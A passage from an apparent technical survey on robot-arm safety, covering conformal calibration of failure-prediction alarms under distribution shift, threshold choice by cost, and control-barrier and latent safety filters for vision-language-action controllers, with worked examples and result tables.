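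The 3.32 warnings per run mentioned earlier occurred on the same unaltered runs used to set the monitor's threshold, so distribution shift can't have caused them. To limit false alarms to one run in twenty, an engineer has to calibrate the threshold on the highest score in each run rather than on the scores at individual time steps.

With the black rectangle, the monitor averaged 10.02 warnings per run, with an average lead time of 182 steps before the logged failure. Since the monitor had learned to recognize only the last 20 steps, the rectangle or something else unrelated to the coming failure probably triggered many of these warnings.

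The labels also miss some harm, because the program deleted logged events from any run that later succeeded. If the arm dropped the mug, then picked it up and shelved it, the steps before the drop counted as normal.

### Calibrating on altered scenes

Engineers can prepare for a shift by creating likely changes in advance. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, did this for SAFE, the predictor that uses a controller's hidden states. They added distracting objects to scenes, used ChatGPT to reword instructions, and reran the controller under these new conditions. They used these runs to train the predictor and to set its threshold.

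The table gives F1 scores, which are high only if a predictor catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. Each score is an average over nine settings, with target false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%.

| Controller | Alarm in every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.527 | 0.713 | 0.753 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.831 | 0.859 | 0.873 |
| π0, physical arm | 0.732 | 0.409 | 0.541 |
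| π0-FAST, physical arm | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four cases. But with π0 on the physical arm, raising an alarm in every run would have scored higher than either method, partly because about 58% of those runs failed. At the 10% setting, which is closer to what an operator would choose, SAFECAST increased the F1 score for π0 from 0.807 to 0.895 in simulation, but from 0.169 to only 0.303 on the physical arm.

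Adding changes in lighting, table texture and grammar generally gave worse results than using only distracting objects and reworded instructions. On the physical arm, a predictor trained in simulation and calibrated on altered physical runs scored 0.523, compared with 0.478 for one that used physical runs for both training and calibration. An engineer with few physical runs may therefore do best to save them for calibration.

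Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore exchangeability and may still fail under changes that nobody thought to create. Some of their calibration sets were also very small. The one for π0 on the physical arm had only 23 successful runs, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 24 (about 4%), even if conditions stay the same.

### Conformal methods for shifted data

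Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to the recorded runs that best represent the new conditions. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each run by the probability of its inputs now divided by their probability during calibration. Suppose a lamp was off in 90 of 100 successful calibration runs and on in 10, but is now on half the time. Runs with the lamp off get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and runs with it on get 0.5/0.1, or 5. The engineer uses the lowest threshold for which the runs scoring above it, together with the new run, have at most 5% of the total weight.

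Weighting makes the threshold less precise. A common estimate of the effective number of runs is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 36 instead of 100. If the lamp is on in the new run, that run alone has 4.8% of the total weight, so the threshold has to be the highest score on record. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a case where some inputs become about 21 times as common. In certain bounds, the calibration set then counts as 21 times smaller.

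Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. Prediction ranges meant to contain 90% of the true values contained only 82.2% after a shift, but 90.8% with the correct weights. This correction depends on three assumptions:

- The same input must still lead to the same range of outcomes. This fails if somebody fills mugs that look empty to the camera.
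- The new conditions must appear in the old data. If the lamp was never on during calibration, no weight can make up for it.
- The engineer must know the weights or estimate them accurately. This is difficult for inputs as complex as camera images, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) names it as a major obstacle to practical use.

*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) proves limits on the actual error when the weights are estimated. *WATCH* (2025) offers a test that runs during deployment and signals when the weights are inaccurate or when the same inputs begin to lead to different outcomes.

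Online conformal prediction instead adjusts the threshold after each result. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use a simple rule that an engineer could apply to alarms in successful runs:

new setting = old setting + γ × (target rate − error)

The error is 1 after a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ controls how fast the setting changes. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.005, one false alarm changes the setting from 5% to 4.525%, which raises the threshold. A successful run without an alarm changes it from 5% to 5.025%, which lowers the threshold slightly.

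This rule works however conditions change, but it guarantees only the long-run average false-alarm rate. With these values, the average after T successful runs is within 191/T of the target. Getting within one percentage point could therefore take up to 19,100 runs, or about three months at 200 runs a day. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied COVID-19 data and found that the rule restored the target rate after a severe shift but made the predictions much less informative.

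The rule also needs the true outcome of each run, but if an alarm stops the robot, nobody knows whether the run would have succeeded. If an engineer used the same rule to limit missed injuries, the threshold would become more cautious only after an injury.

A worst-case method assumes a limit on how much the distribution of scores can change. One measure of change is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. If that distance is at most 3 percentage points, a threshold with a 2% false-alarm rate on old data will have a rate of at most 5% on new data. If the distance could exceed 5 points, no threshold can guarantee a rate of 5% or less.

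*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) applies this idea to the robustness of a stated requirement, so engineers can use it for safety violations as well as task failures. The method predicts the robustness of a run and subtracts a margin for prediction error, with an extra allowance for the shift. In a test with an 80% target, only the version with the extra allowance reached it. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) extends the approach to requirements that also involve space. The limit on the shift is hard to choose because it remains a guess until the engineer has data from the new conditions. By then, recalibrating on those data may be simpler.

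### Limiting missed failures as well

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, set limits on both false alarms and missed failures. They train a predictor on a large set of scenes and add an allowance to its training error. For the total error rate, the allowance is

√((K + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N)

N is the number of scenes, δ is the chance that the limit doesn't hold, and K measures how far training moved the predictor from a starting version fitted to separate data. With 10,000 scenes, δ = 1% and K = 100, the allowance is about 7.4 percentage points. This limit holds with 99% probability for the data the engineer has, while the basic conformal bound holds only on average, but the limit requires far more data.

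Farid and colleagues tested the method on a drone flying among obstacles, counting any collision as a failure. The limit on total error was 12.8% with randomly placed obstacles and 15.4% when some obstacles were hidden behind others. In 30 physical flights, the predictor caught all 11 collisions that would have happened and raised three false alarms. The researchers told these apart by repeating each stopped flight without the predictor, which would be unacceptable if the obstacle were a person.

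They also tested an arm that lifted mugs, but there they counted both failing to lift a mug and pressing on it with more than 20 newtons as failures. The overall error rate therefore doesn't show how well the predictor recognized excessive force.

Farid and colleagues explain why total error is a poor training goal when failures are rare. In one of their examples, 12.5% of runs fail and the predictor sees only part of the cause. The lowest total error then comes from never raising an alarm. They propose minimizing a weighted sum instead:

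(1 − λ) × share of failures missed + λ × share of successes with false alarms

A small λ makes missed failures count for more. But the limits hold only if new scenes come from the same distribution as the training scenes, which is no longer true after somebody raises the shelf.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that can limit missed dangers with much less data. People watch runs and stop any that look unsafe. The system then raises an alarm when the robot comes close to a state where someone stopped an earlier run. Conformal prediction sets the alarm distance so that the alarm catches a chosen share of future unsafe runs, such as 95%. The method can work with about 25 unsafe examples, and the labels mark safety rather than task success. However, it doesn't limit false alarms, and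 it requires conditions to stay the same.

Luo and colleagues, whose 2021 method also limits missed dangers, point out that the misses may be correlated. For a company with many robots, an average miss rate of 5% could therefore include an afternoon when the alarms fail at several sites at once.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate predictor raises mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose 1% of runs contain a violation, and a predictor catches 90% of these but also raises an alarm in 10% of the other runs. In 10,000 runs, we would expect:

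| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With a violation | 100 | 90 |
| Without a violation | 9,900 | 990 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. That share would rise to 32% if violations occurred in 5% of runs, and fall below 1% if they occurred in 0.1%. For half of the alarms to be correct at the original violation rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9%.

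### Choosing a threshold by cost

Researchers disagree about whether missed failures or false alarms matter more. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) accepts some missed failures because it considers avoiding false alarms more important for safe deployment. Farid and colleagues generally prioritize avoiding missed failures. The better choice depends on the consequences of each error.

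Suppose a stop costs $1 of somebody's time, a missed task costs $3 and an injury costs $10,000. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a stop always prevents the loss. Stopping is then worthwhile when the probability of the loss multiplied by its cost is more than $1, so the probability must exceed one in three for a missed task but only one in 10,000 for an injury.

The next table compares three settings over 10,000 runs. One column assumes that 100 of those runs would injure someone unless stopped, and the other assumes that 2,000 would fail the task harmlessly. Each total includes the losses from all stops and the losses the alarm failed to prevent.

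| Setting | Share caught | False alarms | Cost when predicting injuries | Cost when predicting missed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0% | 0% | $1,000,000 | $6,000 |
| High threshold | 60% | 1% | $400,159 | $3,680 |
| Medium threshold | 90% | 10% | $101,080 | $3,200 |
| Low threshold | 99% | 50% | $15,049 | $6,040 |

The low threshold gives by far the lowest loss for injuries, but for missed tasks it gives a higher loss than having no alarm. A combined alarm for any failure would therefore either miss too many injuries or stop too many runs for harmless mistakes. The engineer needs a separate score and threshold for violations, and may need several if the violations differ greatly in severity.

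The low threshold also stops about half of all runs, and one person still gets hurt. With these figures, the sensible decision would be to improve the controller or the predictor before anyone works beside the arm. Because money is a poor measure of injury, an operator may prefer to set a maximum miss rate for injuries, then choose the threshold that meets it with the fewest false alarms.

The right threshold also depends on how common violations are in the new conditions. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns that a change in the mix of outcomes can invalidate a conformal guarantee, just as a change in the images can. If people reach past the arm five times as often at a new site, the same score may mean a higher probability of injury, so the alarm should go off at a lower score.

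### Signs of a bad threshold in use

Alarms that cluster at one site or time of day suggest that the threshold doesn't suit those conditions, and the overall rate can hide this. Suppose false alarms occur in 27 of 900 successful daytime runs and 23 of 100 successful evening runs. The overall rate is 5%, but it is 3% by day and 23% in the evening. If the calibration data had the same mix of day and evening runs, the conformal guarantee may still hold, because it covers only the average rate.

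An engineer can fix this by calibrating each site or time of day separately, provided each has enough recorded runs. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* likewise recommends new calibration data for each setting, such as a different clinic. An automatic shift detector may not show which settings need recalibration. In the COVID-19 study, two standard detectors reported a shift in every task, whether or not the shift had made the predictions worse.

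The engineer should first check whether the extra alarms are false, because the robot may really be more dangerous in the evening. A sudden increase could come from a moved camera, and a gradual one from wear. A site with unusually few alarms also needs checking, because a shift that lowers the scores hides failures. Reviewing a random sample of runs without alarms can reveal missed violations.

Operators may also start to ignore the alarms. In the example with 1% violations, they would find nothing wrong after eleven out of twelve alarms. They might respond more slowly, dismiss alarms without looking, or ask for a higher threshold. If they act on only half of the alarms, a predictor that catches 90% of violations can help prevent at most 45% of them. Raising the threshold would reduce alarms but miss more violations. The engineer could instead log predicted missed grasps and save the audible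 alarm for predicted harm.

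## Correcting unsafe actions when hazards can be measured

An alarm prevents harm only if a person or system acts on it in time. When engineers can express a hazard as a quantity such as distance, speed or force, they can place a safety filter between the learned controller and the motors. The filter checks every command, passes on the safe ones and replaces each unsafe one with the nearest safe command. Unlike a failure predictor, it can also prevent harm in runs that would have succeeded at the task.

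### Safe sets

Suppose the arm must stay at least 0.3 m from the person's hand. An arm 0.31 m away satisfies this rule. But if it is approaching at 1 m/s and can brake at no more than 2 m/s², it needs 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 m to stop, so even if it brakes fully, it will end up 0.06 m from the hand.

Checking the current distance is therefore not enough. A filter has to keep the robot inside a safe set, a collection of states that all satisfy the constraint and from which the robot can always choose an action that keeps it in the collection. Here a state consists of the distance d and the approach speed v. If the hand stays still, the largest safe set contains every state with

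d − v²/4 ≥ 0.3

At 0.5 m from the hand, the arm can therefore approach at up to 0.89 m/s and still stop in time.

### The barrier condition in one dimension

A control barrier function, h, is a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

The engineer chooses the gain γ, a positive number. Far from the edge, h is allowed to fall quickly, but at the edge, where h is zero, it is not allowed to fall at all.

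To keep the example simple, assume that the hand stays still and that the arm reaches any commanded speed at once. With a margin of 0.3 m and a gain of 2 per second, the speed limit at 0.5 m follows in four steps:

1. The barrier function is h = d − 0.3, so h = 0.2.
2. Approaching at speed v reduces the distance by v metres every second, so h changes at a rate of −v.
3. The condition becomes −v ≥ −2 × 0.2.
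4. Therefore v ≤ 0.4 m/s.

If the controller proposes 1.0 m/s, the filter sends 0.4 m/s to the motors. The limit drops to 0.2 m/s at a distance of 0.4 m and to zero at 0.3 m. An arm that always moves at the limit would be about 0.33 m from the hand after one second and would never reach 0.3 m. If the arm starts at 0.2 m, h is −0.1 and the condition requires it to retreat at 0.2 m/s or faster.

A higher gain restricts the controller less but corrects it later. With a gain of 10 per second, the arm could keep moving at 1.0 m/s until it was 0.4 m from the hand, but would then have to brake at 10 m/s², which a real arm may not manage. The arm's permitted speed also depends on the hand's motion. If the hand moves towards the arm at 0.3 m/s, the arm may approach at only 0.1 m/s, and if the hand moves at 1 m/s, the arm must retreat at 0.6 m/s.

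The same condition works for other measurable quantities. The table uses a gain of 2 per second and invented values:

| Quantity | h | Current value | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the hand | Distance − 0.3 m | 0.5 m | Approaching at up to 0.4 m/s |
| Tilt of the full mug | 15° − tilt | 10° | Tilting further at up to 10° per second |
| Force on a cupboard | 200 N − force | 150 N | Pressing harder by up to 100 N per second |
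| Speed of the arm | 0.5 m/s − speed | 0.2 m/s | Accelerating at up to 0.6 m/s² |

To limit the force, the filter also needs a model of how much harder the arm will press after a given command, which depends on how stiff the cupboard is.

### Finding the nearest safe command

A real command has several parts, such as the gripper's velocity in three directions. The filter looks for the command u that is closest to the controller's proposal and still satisfies the barrier condition:

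minimize ‖u − u_proposed‖²

subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γh(x), with u within the robot's limits

Here x is the robot's state, f describes how the state changes without a command, g describes the effect of the command, and ∇h describes how h changes with the state. The left side of the inequality is the rate of change of h. A problem that minimizes a squared distance under linear constraints is called a quadratic program, and a computer can solve a small one in about a millisecond.

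If the controller commands 1.0 m/s towards the hand and 0.5 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the hand to 0.4 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The arm may therefore slide past the hand and still reach the shelf.

Engineers can add one constraint for each hazard and each part of the arm, but the constraints may conflict. If the gripper is between two hands, each 0.25 m away, it would have to retreat from both at once, so no command satisfies both constraints. The filter then needs a fallback, such as stopping.

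### What a barrier leaves unconstrained

A safety filter can satisfy its constraint while making another variable grow without bound. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three variables. The filter keeps x₁ from falling below zero, x₂ is the rate at which x₁ changes, and x₃ changes at a rate of x₃ + 3x₁ + x₂. The filter's conditions also keep 3x₁ + x₂ from becoming negative, so once x₃ is positive, it grows at least as fast as eᵗ. Without the filter, the original controller kept x₁ above zero and x₃ bounded, but only by letting x₁ fall faster than the filter allows.

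In another of their simulations, a motorized cart balanced a pole. The filter kept the pole within 60° of upright, but the cart drifted further and further away. When the cart also had a motor that turned the pole directly, the researchers stopped the drift by adding a second condition to the quadratic program.

Their minimum-phase conditions are a way to check for this problem in advance. Roughly, they require that the quantities outside the constraint can settle even though the filter permits pushes in only one direction. The gain may also have to be high enough. In the cart example without the second motor, a controller designed to meet these conditions still let the cart drift with a gain of 2, but not with a gain of 10. The analysis assumes motors of unlimited strength, so a real robot could do worse.

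If a safety filter constrains only the gripper, the arm's elbow can still swing into somebody. A mobile robot can also roll away. An engineer should therefore test the whole robot with the filter running, and record how every joint moves as well as the distance that the filter protects.

### Computing the largest safe set

The safe set for the arm and hand is simple enough to write down. For most robots, engineers have to guess a barrier function, and a bad guess may be too cautious in some states and unsafe in others. For example, a rule that ignores speed can keep a slow arm needlessly far from an obstacle and let a fast one get too close.

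Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set instead. It assigns each state a value V, the smallest safety margin the robot will have from then on if it acts optimally under the worst possible disturbances. The largest safe set consists of all states where V is at least zero. For the braking arm, V = d − 0.3 − v²/4. When d is 0.5 m and v is 0.8 m/s, V is 0.04, so the arm can still stop in time. At the same distance and 1.0 m/s, V is −0.05, so it can't.

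In general, a program divides the states into a grid and works backwards in time. It starts with each state's current margin, then repeatedly lowers the value of any state whose best available action leads to a state with a lower value. With 100 grid values per quantity, a grid over distance and speed has 10,000 points. Six quantities need a trillion points, and the 14 joint positions and speeds of a seven-joint arm would need 10²⁸. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Tonkens and Herbert, 2022) puts the practical limit at about six quantities.

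Their method starts from an engineer's guess instead of the current margin. Each round leaves the barrier function at least as safe as before, and the final version is valid, but the limit on dimensions remains. Borquez and colleagues avoided the grid by training a neural network to approximate V for a simulated rocket with six state variables. Training took about two hours on one graphics processor. A learned approximation can be wrong, so they also estimated a bound on its error from samples.

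A filter can use the value V to leave the controller's actions unchanged until the robot reaches the edge of the safe set, then switch to the most evasive action. This interferes as rarely as possible, but Borquez and colleagues warn that the sudden switching makes the robot jerk. A barrier condition slows the arm earlier and more smoothly.

### Four filters for VLA models

VLA models output motions without calculating where the obstacles are, so a filter has to obtain those positions separately. The first of the four filters below is AEGIS, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, published in December 2025. It works as follows:

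1. At the start of a run, a vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at an image of the scene and names the one object most likely to be in the way.
2. An object detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras measure its surface as a cloud of points.
3. A program removes stray points and encloses the rest in the smallest possible ellipsoid. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper.
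4. At every step, the quadratic program corrects the controller's command if it would bring the two ellipsoids together too quickly.

Correcting a command takes about 0.36 milliseconds, less than 2% of the control cycle.

Hu and colleagues tested the AEGIS filter on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark they built from 16 LIBERO tasks. Each task has two versions, one with an obstacle close to the target object and one with an obstacle in the arm's path. They ran each version 50 times, for 1,600 runs. The filter reduced the share of π0.5 runs with a collision from 82.9% to 31.1%.

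AEGIS identifies its obstacle only once, so it can't follow a moving one. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) presents a filter that updates its obstacles at every step. It uses one of π0.5's attention heads, which are small parts of the network that give some regions of the image more weight than others. This head gives the most weight to the object the controller is about to approach. The filter treats that object as the target and every other object as an obstacle. If the head's weights don't clearly indicate a target, the filter treats everything as an obstacle. The whole process takes 49 milliseconds per step on a powerful workstation, just within the 50 available.

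In Park and colleagues' version of SafeLIBERO with moving obstacles, the filter reduced the average collision rate from 76% to 27%. With a filter that was given the obstacle's exact starting position but no updates, collisions still occurred in 71% of runs. A weakness of the design is that the attention head follows the object the controller chooses, which may not be the one in the instruction. If the arm reaches for the wrong mug, the filter will probably stop protecting that mug.

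Both filters guard only the gripper. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, September 2026) presents a filter that also guards the wrist and forearm, using five ellipsoids with one constraint each. The filter measures the hazard's shape once, then follows its movement in the camera image about four times a second. Across six patterns of motion, including one with a stationary hazard, the collision rate fell from 65.6% to 27.3%. On a small physical arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it.

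*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, September 2026) protects the entire arm and whatever it is holding. It divides the workspace into small cubes and marks the occupied ones. It then solves Poisson's equation to get a barrier function that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in the space between obstacles. The filter applies the barrier condition to hundreds of points on the arm, and adds points around any object the gripper picks up.

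Smaller cubes represent the scene better but take longer to process. One update took 6.5 milliseconds with 3 cm cubes and 262 milliseconds with 1 cm cubes. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore used small cubes only around the task and large ones elsewhere, which brought the update time to 8.5 milliseconds.

The table gives results for π0.5 in simulation, in percent of runs:

| Filter | What it guards | Obstacles | Collisions, without → with | Task success, without → with |
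|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Gripper | One, still | 82.9 → 31.1 | 57.8 → 67.5 |
| Attention-guided | Gripper | One moving, others still | 76.3 → 26.9 | 69.4 → 69.1 |
| Multi-link | Gripper, wrist and forearm | One, usually moving | 65.6 → 27.3 | 62.9 → 61.4 |
| VLPSA | Whole arm and held object | All, still | 76.9 → 8.8 | 49.1 → 55.5 |

These collision rates are not directly comparable because the studies counted collisions differently. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran AEGIS under their own rules, where it collided in 27.0% of runs, about three times VLPSA's rate. In Agarwal's tests with moving hazards, AEGIS collided in 35.7% of runs, compared with 27.3% for the multi-link filter.

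### Where the remaining collisions come from

Hu and colleagues prove that AEGIS prevents the gripper from hitting the obstacle if the system has picked the right obstacle and the two ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper. Almost a third of their filtered runs still had a collision. In practice, the vision-language model sometimes selects the wrong object, the detector sometimes gets the obstacle's position wrong, and the program discards the outermost 20% of the measured points, which may include part of the obstacle.

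Errors in a hazard's estimated position reduce the safety margin. If the camera places a person's hand 5 cm too far away, an arm that should stop at 0.3 m will stop at 0.25 m. An engineer can add the largest likely error to the margin, but this doesn't help if the camera misses the hand altogether. Agarwal measured the effect of position errors by moving the hazard's ellipsoid away from its estimated position. The filter kept 92% of its benefit with a shift of 2.5 cm, but only 73% with 5 cm.

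Perception explains only part of the problem. In one of Agarwal's tests, the hazard moved 30 cm and then stopped, and the filter received increasingly accurate information about it:

| Information available to the filter | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
| Position at the start only | 30.3% |
| Position tracked by camera | 22.4% |
| Estimated shape, true motion | 20.2% |
| True shape and true motion | 18.4% |

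Even with perfect information, collisions occurred in 18.4% of runs. Agarwal names several other weaknesses but doesn't report how many collisions each one caused. The filter doesn't guard the elbow or upper arm, it only approximates how each part of the arm will move, and it doesn't account for the hazard's speed between updates. If the quadratic program has no solution, the robot carries out the controller's original command. Park and colleagues use an emergency stop in that situation, which seems a better default around people.

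Held objects probably cause many of the remaining collisions. In about half of those across Agarwal's six conditions, the hazard moved but the simulator recorded no contact between it and the robot, so something the arm was carrying may have pushed it. When Wilkinson and colleagues removed the points around the held object, VLPSA's collision rate rose from 8.8% to 23.3%. A filter that guards only the arm would likewise let the arm hit the person's hand with the mug.

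Wilkinson and colleagues attribute VLPSA's remaining collisions to three causes: obstacles the sensors missed, objects that slipped in the gripper, and quirks in how the simulator handles contact. In simulation, they supplied some of the scene information directly, so a physical robot may have more trouble with perception. On their physical robot, the program ignores anything detected within a small distance of the arm's surface, to avoid mistaking the arm for an obstacle. It could therefore miss a hand already resting on the arm at the start.

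A filter that predicts a collision correctly still has to find a safe alternative. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) reports that a filter with perfect predictions, obtained by looking ahead in an exact simulator, raised the share of safe runs by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points in all eight combinations of controller and benchmark. But in one combination, the share reached only 63.4%, up from 40.4%.

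Hazard speed is another limit. Agarwal's hazards moved at 5 cm per second, so they traveled little more than 1 cm between position updates. A hand moving at 1 m/s would travel 25 cm. Wilkinson and colleagues updated their map 40 times a second on a physical arm, which completed two tasks while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace. But they note that a sufficiently fast obstacle will always move too fast for either the sensors or the motors to keep up. Their demonstration also didn't measure how often the filter fails around people, and neither does SafeLIBERO, whose obstacles are all objects.

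### Effects on task success

A filter that overrides the controller can raise or lower a robot's task success. AEGIS raised π0.5's average success by almost 10 percentage points, because the unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle that then blocked its target. But success on the group of long tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. With the attention-guided filter and moving obstacles, average success hardly changed, though it rose from 48.5% to 78.5% on one group of tasks and fell from 86.5% to 66.5% on another.

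With the multi-link filter, Agarwal found no significant change in success, though the data were too uncertain to rule out a difference of more than three points. His results for still hazards, with the hazard's position measured once at the start, show all four outcomes:

| | No filter | Multi-link filter |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 15.1% | 52.9% |
| Unsafe success | 44.9% | 8.7% |
| Benign failure | 1.5% | 21.9% |
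| Violating failure | 38.5% | 16.5% |

Total success was 60.0% without the filter and 61.6% with it. The filter removed most of the unsafe successes, and more than a fifth of runs now ended with the hazard untouched and the task unfinished. This is a large improvement for an operator who cares about the hazard.

The choice between filters can depend on the same trade-off. In Wilkinson and colleagues' comparison, AEGIS succeeded in 68.1% of runs and VLPSA in 55.5%, but their safe success rates were similar, at 54.4% and 52.1%. VLPSA's extra failures were therefore mostly runs that AEGIS would have completed unsafely. On the tasks that vary the target object, VLPSA reduced success from 49.5% to 39.0% while nearly doubling safe success. Some of these runs failed because the controller reached for an object that the filter was protecting.

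Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, argue that filters don't have to cost any performance. They consider a controller that learns by trial and error with the filter switched on. A perfect filter turns every unsafe action into a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. The controller can therefore still do anything that is safe, and nothing else. The best behavior it can learn with the filter is the best safe behavior there is. Their proof requires that:

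- the filter blocks an action only if it would take the robot out of the largest safe set
- every training run starts inside that set
- the robot uses the same filter in training and in deployment
- the rewards are bounded, and neither they nor the way the world responds to actions change over time
- the learning method would also find the best behavior in an ordinary task without a filter

They tested this on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or circle inside a wall. One filter simulated each proposed action and allowed it only if the car could still come to a safe stop. With this filter, the car had no collisions in five training runs and eventually earned at least as much reward as cars trained without a filter. A second filter, based on a learned estimate of V, allowed some collisions, though fewer than occurred without a filter.

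The theorem doesn't cover the four filters above, because engineers added them to a controller that had learned by imitation without a filter. A barrier filter also blocks some safe actions. In the example with the hand, it limits the arm to 0.4 m/s, even though an arm that brakes at 2 m/s² could safely approach at 0.89 m/s. The theorem compares the filtered controller only with other safe ones. If the quickest way to the shelf passes too close to the hand, any effective filter will make the robot slower.

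### States the controller has never seen

A filter that pushes the arm around an obstacle can itself cause a distribution shift by moving the arm to a position that no demonstration covered. Hu and colleagues saw AEGIS steer the arm over an obstacle to an unusual height, after which the controller sometimes behaved erratically and never returned to its task.

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (November 2026) measured this on a physical arm and tested a remedy. The robot had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle in its direct path. They trained π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 on 200 demonstrations per task. In the standard version, the demonstrator always took the direct route. In the other two versions, 150 of the demonstrations either followed curved and sideways routes with no obstacle in the way, or went around an obstacle to the left, to the right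 or over the top.

The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the robot completed its task:

| Controller and task | Direct routes, no filter | Direct routes, filter | Varied routes, filter | Routes around obstacles, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

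Every unfiltered run in the table hit the obstacle, and no filtered run did. But when the demonstrations showed only direct routes, the filter made π0.5 fail at its task almost every time. Using the same number of more varied demonstrations raised its filtered success rate above the unfiltered level.

The routes without obstacles are especially practical because an engineer can record them without knowing which hazards the robot will meet. They also helped when Huang and colleagues changed the obstacle's size, type or position. Some of the benefit carried over between tasks. With 100 direct demonstrations of closing the drawer and 100 of carrying the sponge around obstacles, π0.5 succeeded on the drawer task 65% of the time, compared with 5% with direct demonstrations alone.

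Slowing the arm along its planned path would avoid the shift, but Huang and colleagues point out that the arm still couldn't get around an obstacle blocking that path.

Varied demonstrations don't replace the filter. In the sponge task without the filter, π0.5 avoided the obstacle in 80% of runs after training on varied routes and in 65% after training on routes around obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, those figures fell to 50% and 35%.

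All of these filters depend on sensors that can locate the hazard and a formula that describes it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compared learned filters given the obstacles' true positions with filters that had to infer those positions from images. The filters given true positions preserved more task success, with similar or fewer collisions.

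## Correcting unsafe actions when hazards must be learned

A distance formula can keep a robot arm away from a laptop, but it can't express when coffee will slosh out of a mug or a stack of plates will topple. A knife laid across a power cable is dangerous because of what the objects are, not how close they are. People can usually recognize these hazards in a photograph, so engineers can train a safety filter on labeled images instead of writing a formula.

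### How a latent safety filter works

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced the latent safety filter, which estimates a safe set inside a world model. Its name comes from the latent state, the list of numbers into which a world model compresses the camera images. An engineer builds the filter in four steps:

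1. Train a world model on recordings of the robot, including some failures, so that it can predict the next latent state after any action.
2. Label the recorded images as safe or failed, and train a classifier that gives safe latent states a positive score and failed ones a negative score.
3. Use reinforcement learning to estimate each state's value, the lowest score the robot will reach from then on if it acts as safely as possible. All the practice runs take place inside the world model, so this step causes no real spills. It also produces a safety policy, which chooses the action that leads to the highest value.
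4. While the robot works, predict the state that the controller's next command will lead to. If its value is at or below a small margin, such as 0.3, carry out the safety policy's action instead.

The calculation in the third step is a version of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′)}

Here z is the current latent state, ℓ(z) is its classifier score, and z′ is the predicted next state. Suppose a mug has tipped past its balance point but no coffee has come out yet. The classifier might score this state 0.6. If the best available motion leads to a state with a value of −0.8, the tipped state's value is also −0.8.

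One step earlier, the mug is only slightly tilted and scores 0.7. Jerking the arm would lead to the tipped state, while slowing down would lead to a state with a value of 0.9. The current state's value is therefore 0.7. The filter blocks the jerk but lets the arm slow down.

### Tests on a car, blocks and candy

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, because they could calculate the exact safe set for comparison. The filter classified 97.6% of states correctly from images, compared with 98.0% for a learned filter that received the car's true position. Its safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting points where avoidance was possible.

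In the second test, a simulated arm lifted a green block from between two red ones. The arm was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. The table compares the latent filter with an older method that estimates the risk of a future violation and blocks actions when that risk exceeds a chosen threshold. Each row covers 50 runs.

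| Filter | Safe success | Red block toppled | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk threshold of 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk threshold of 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

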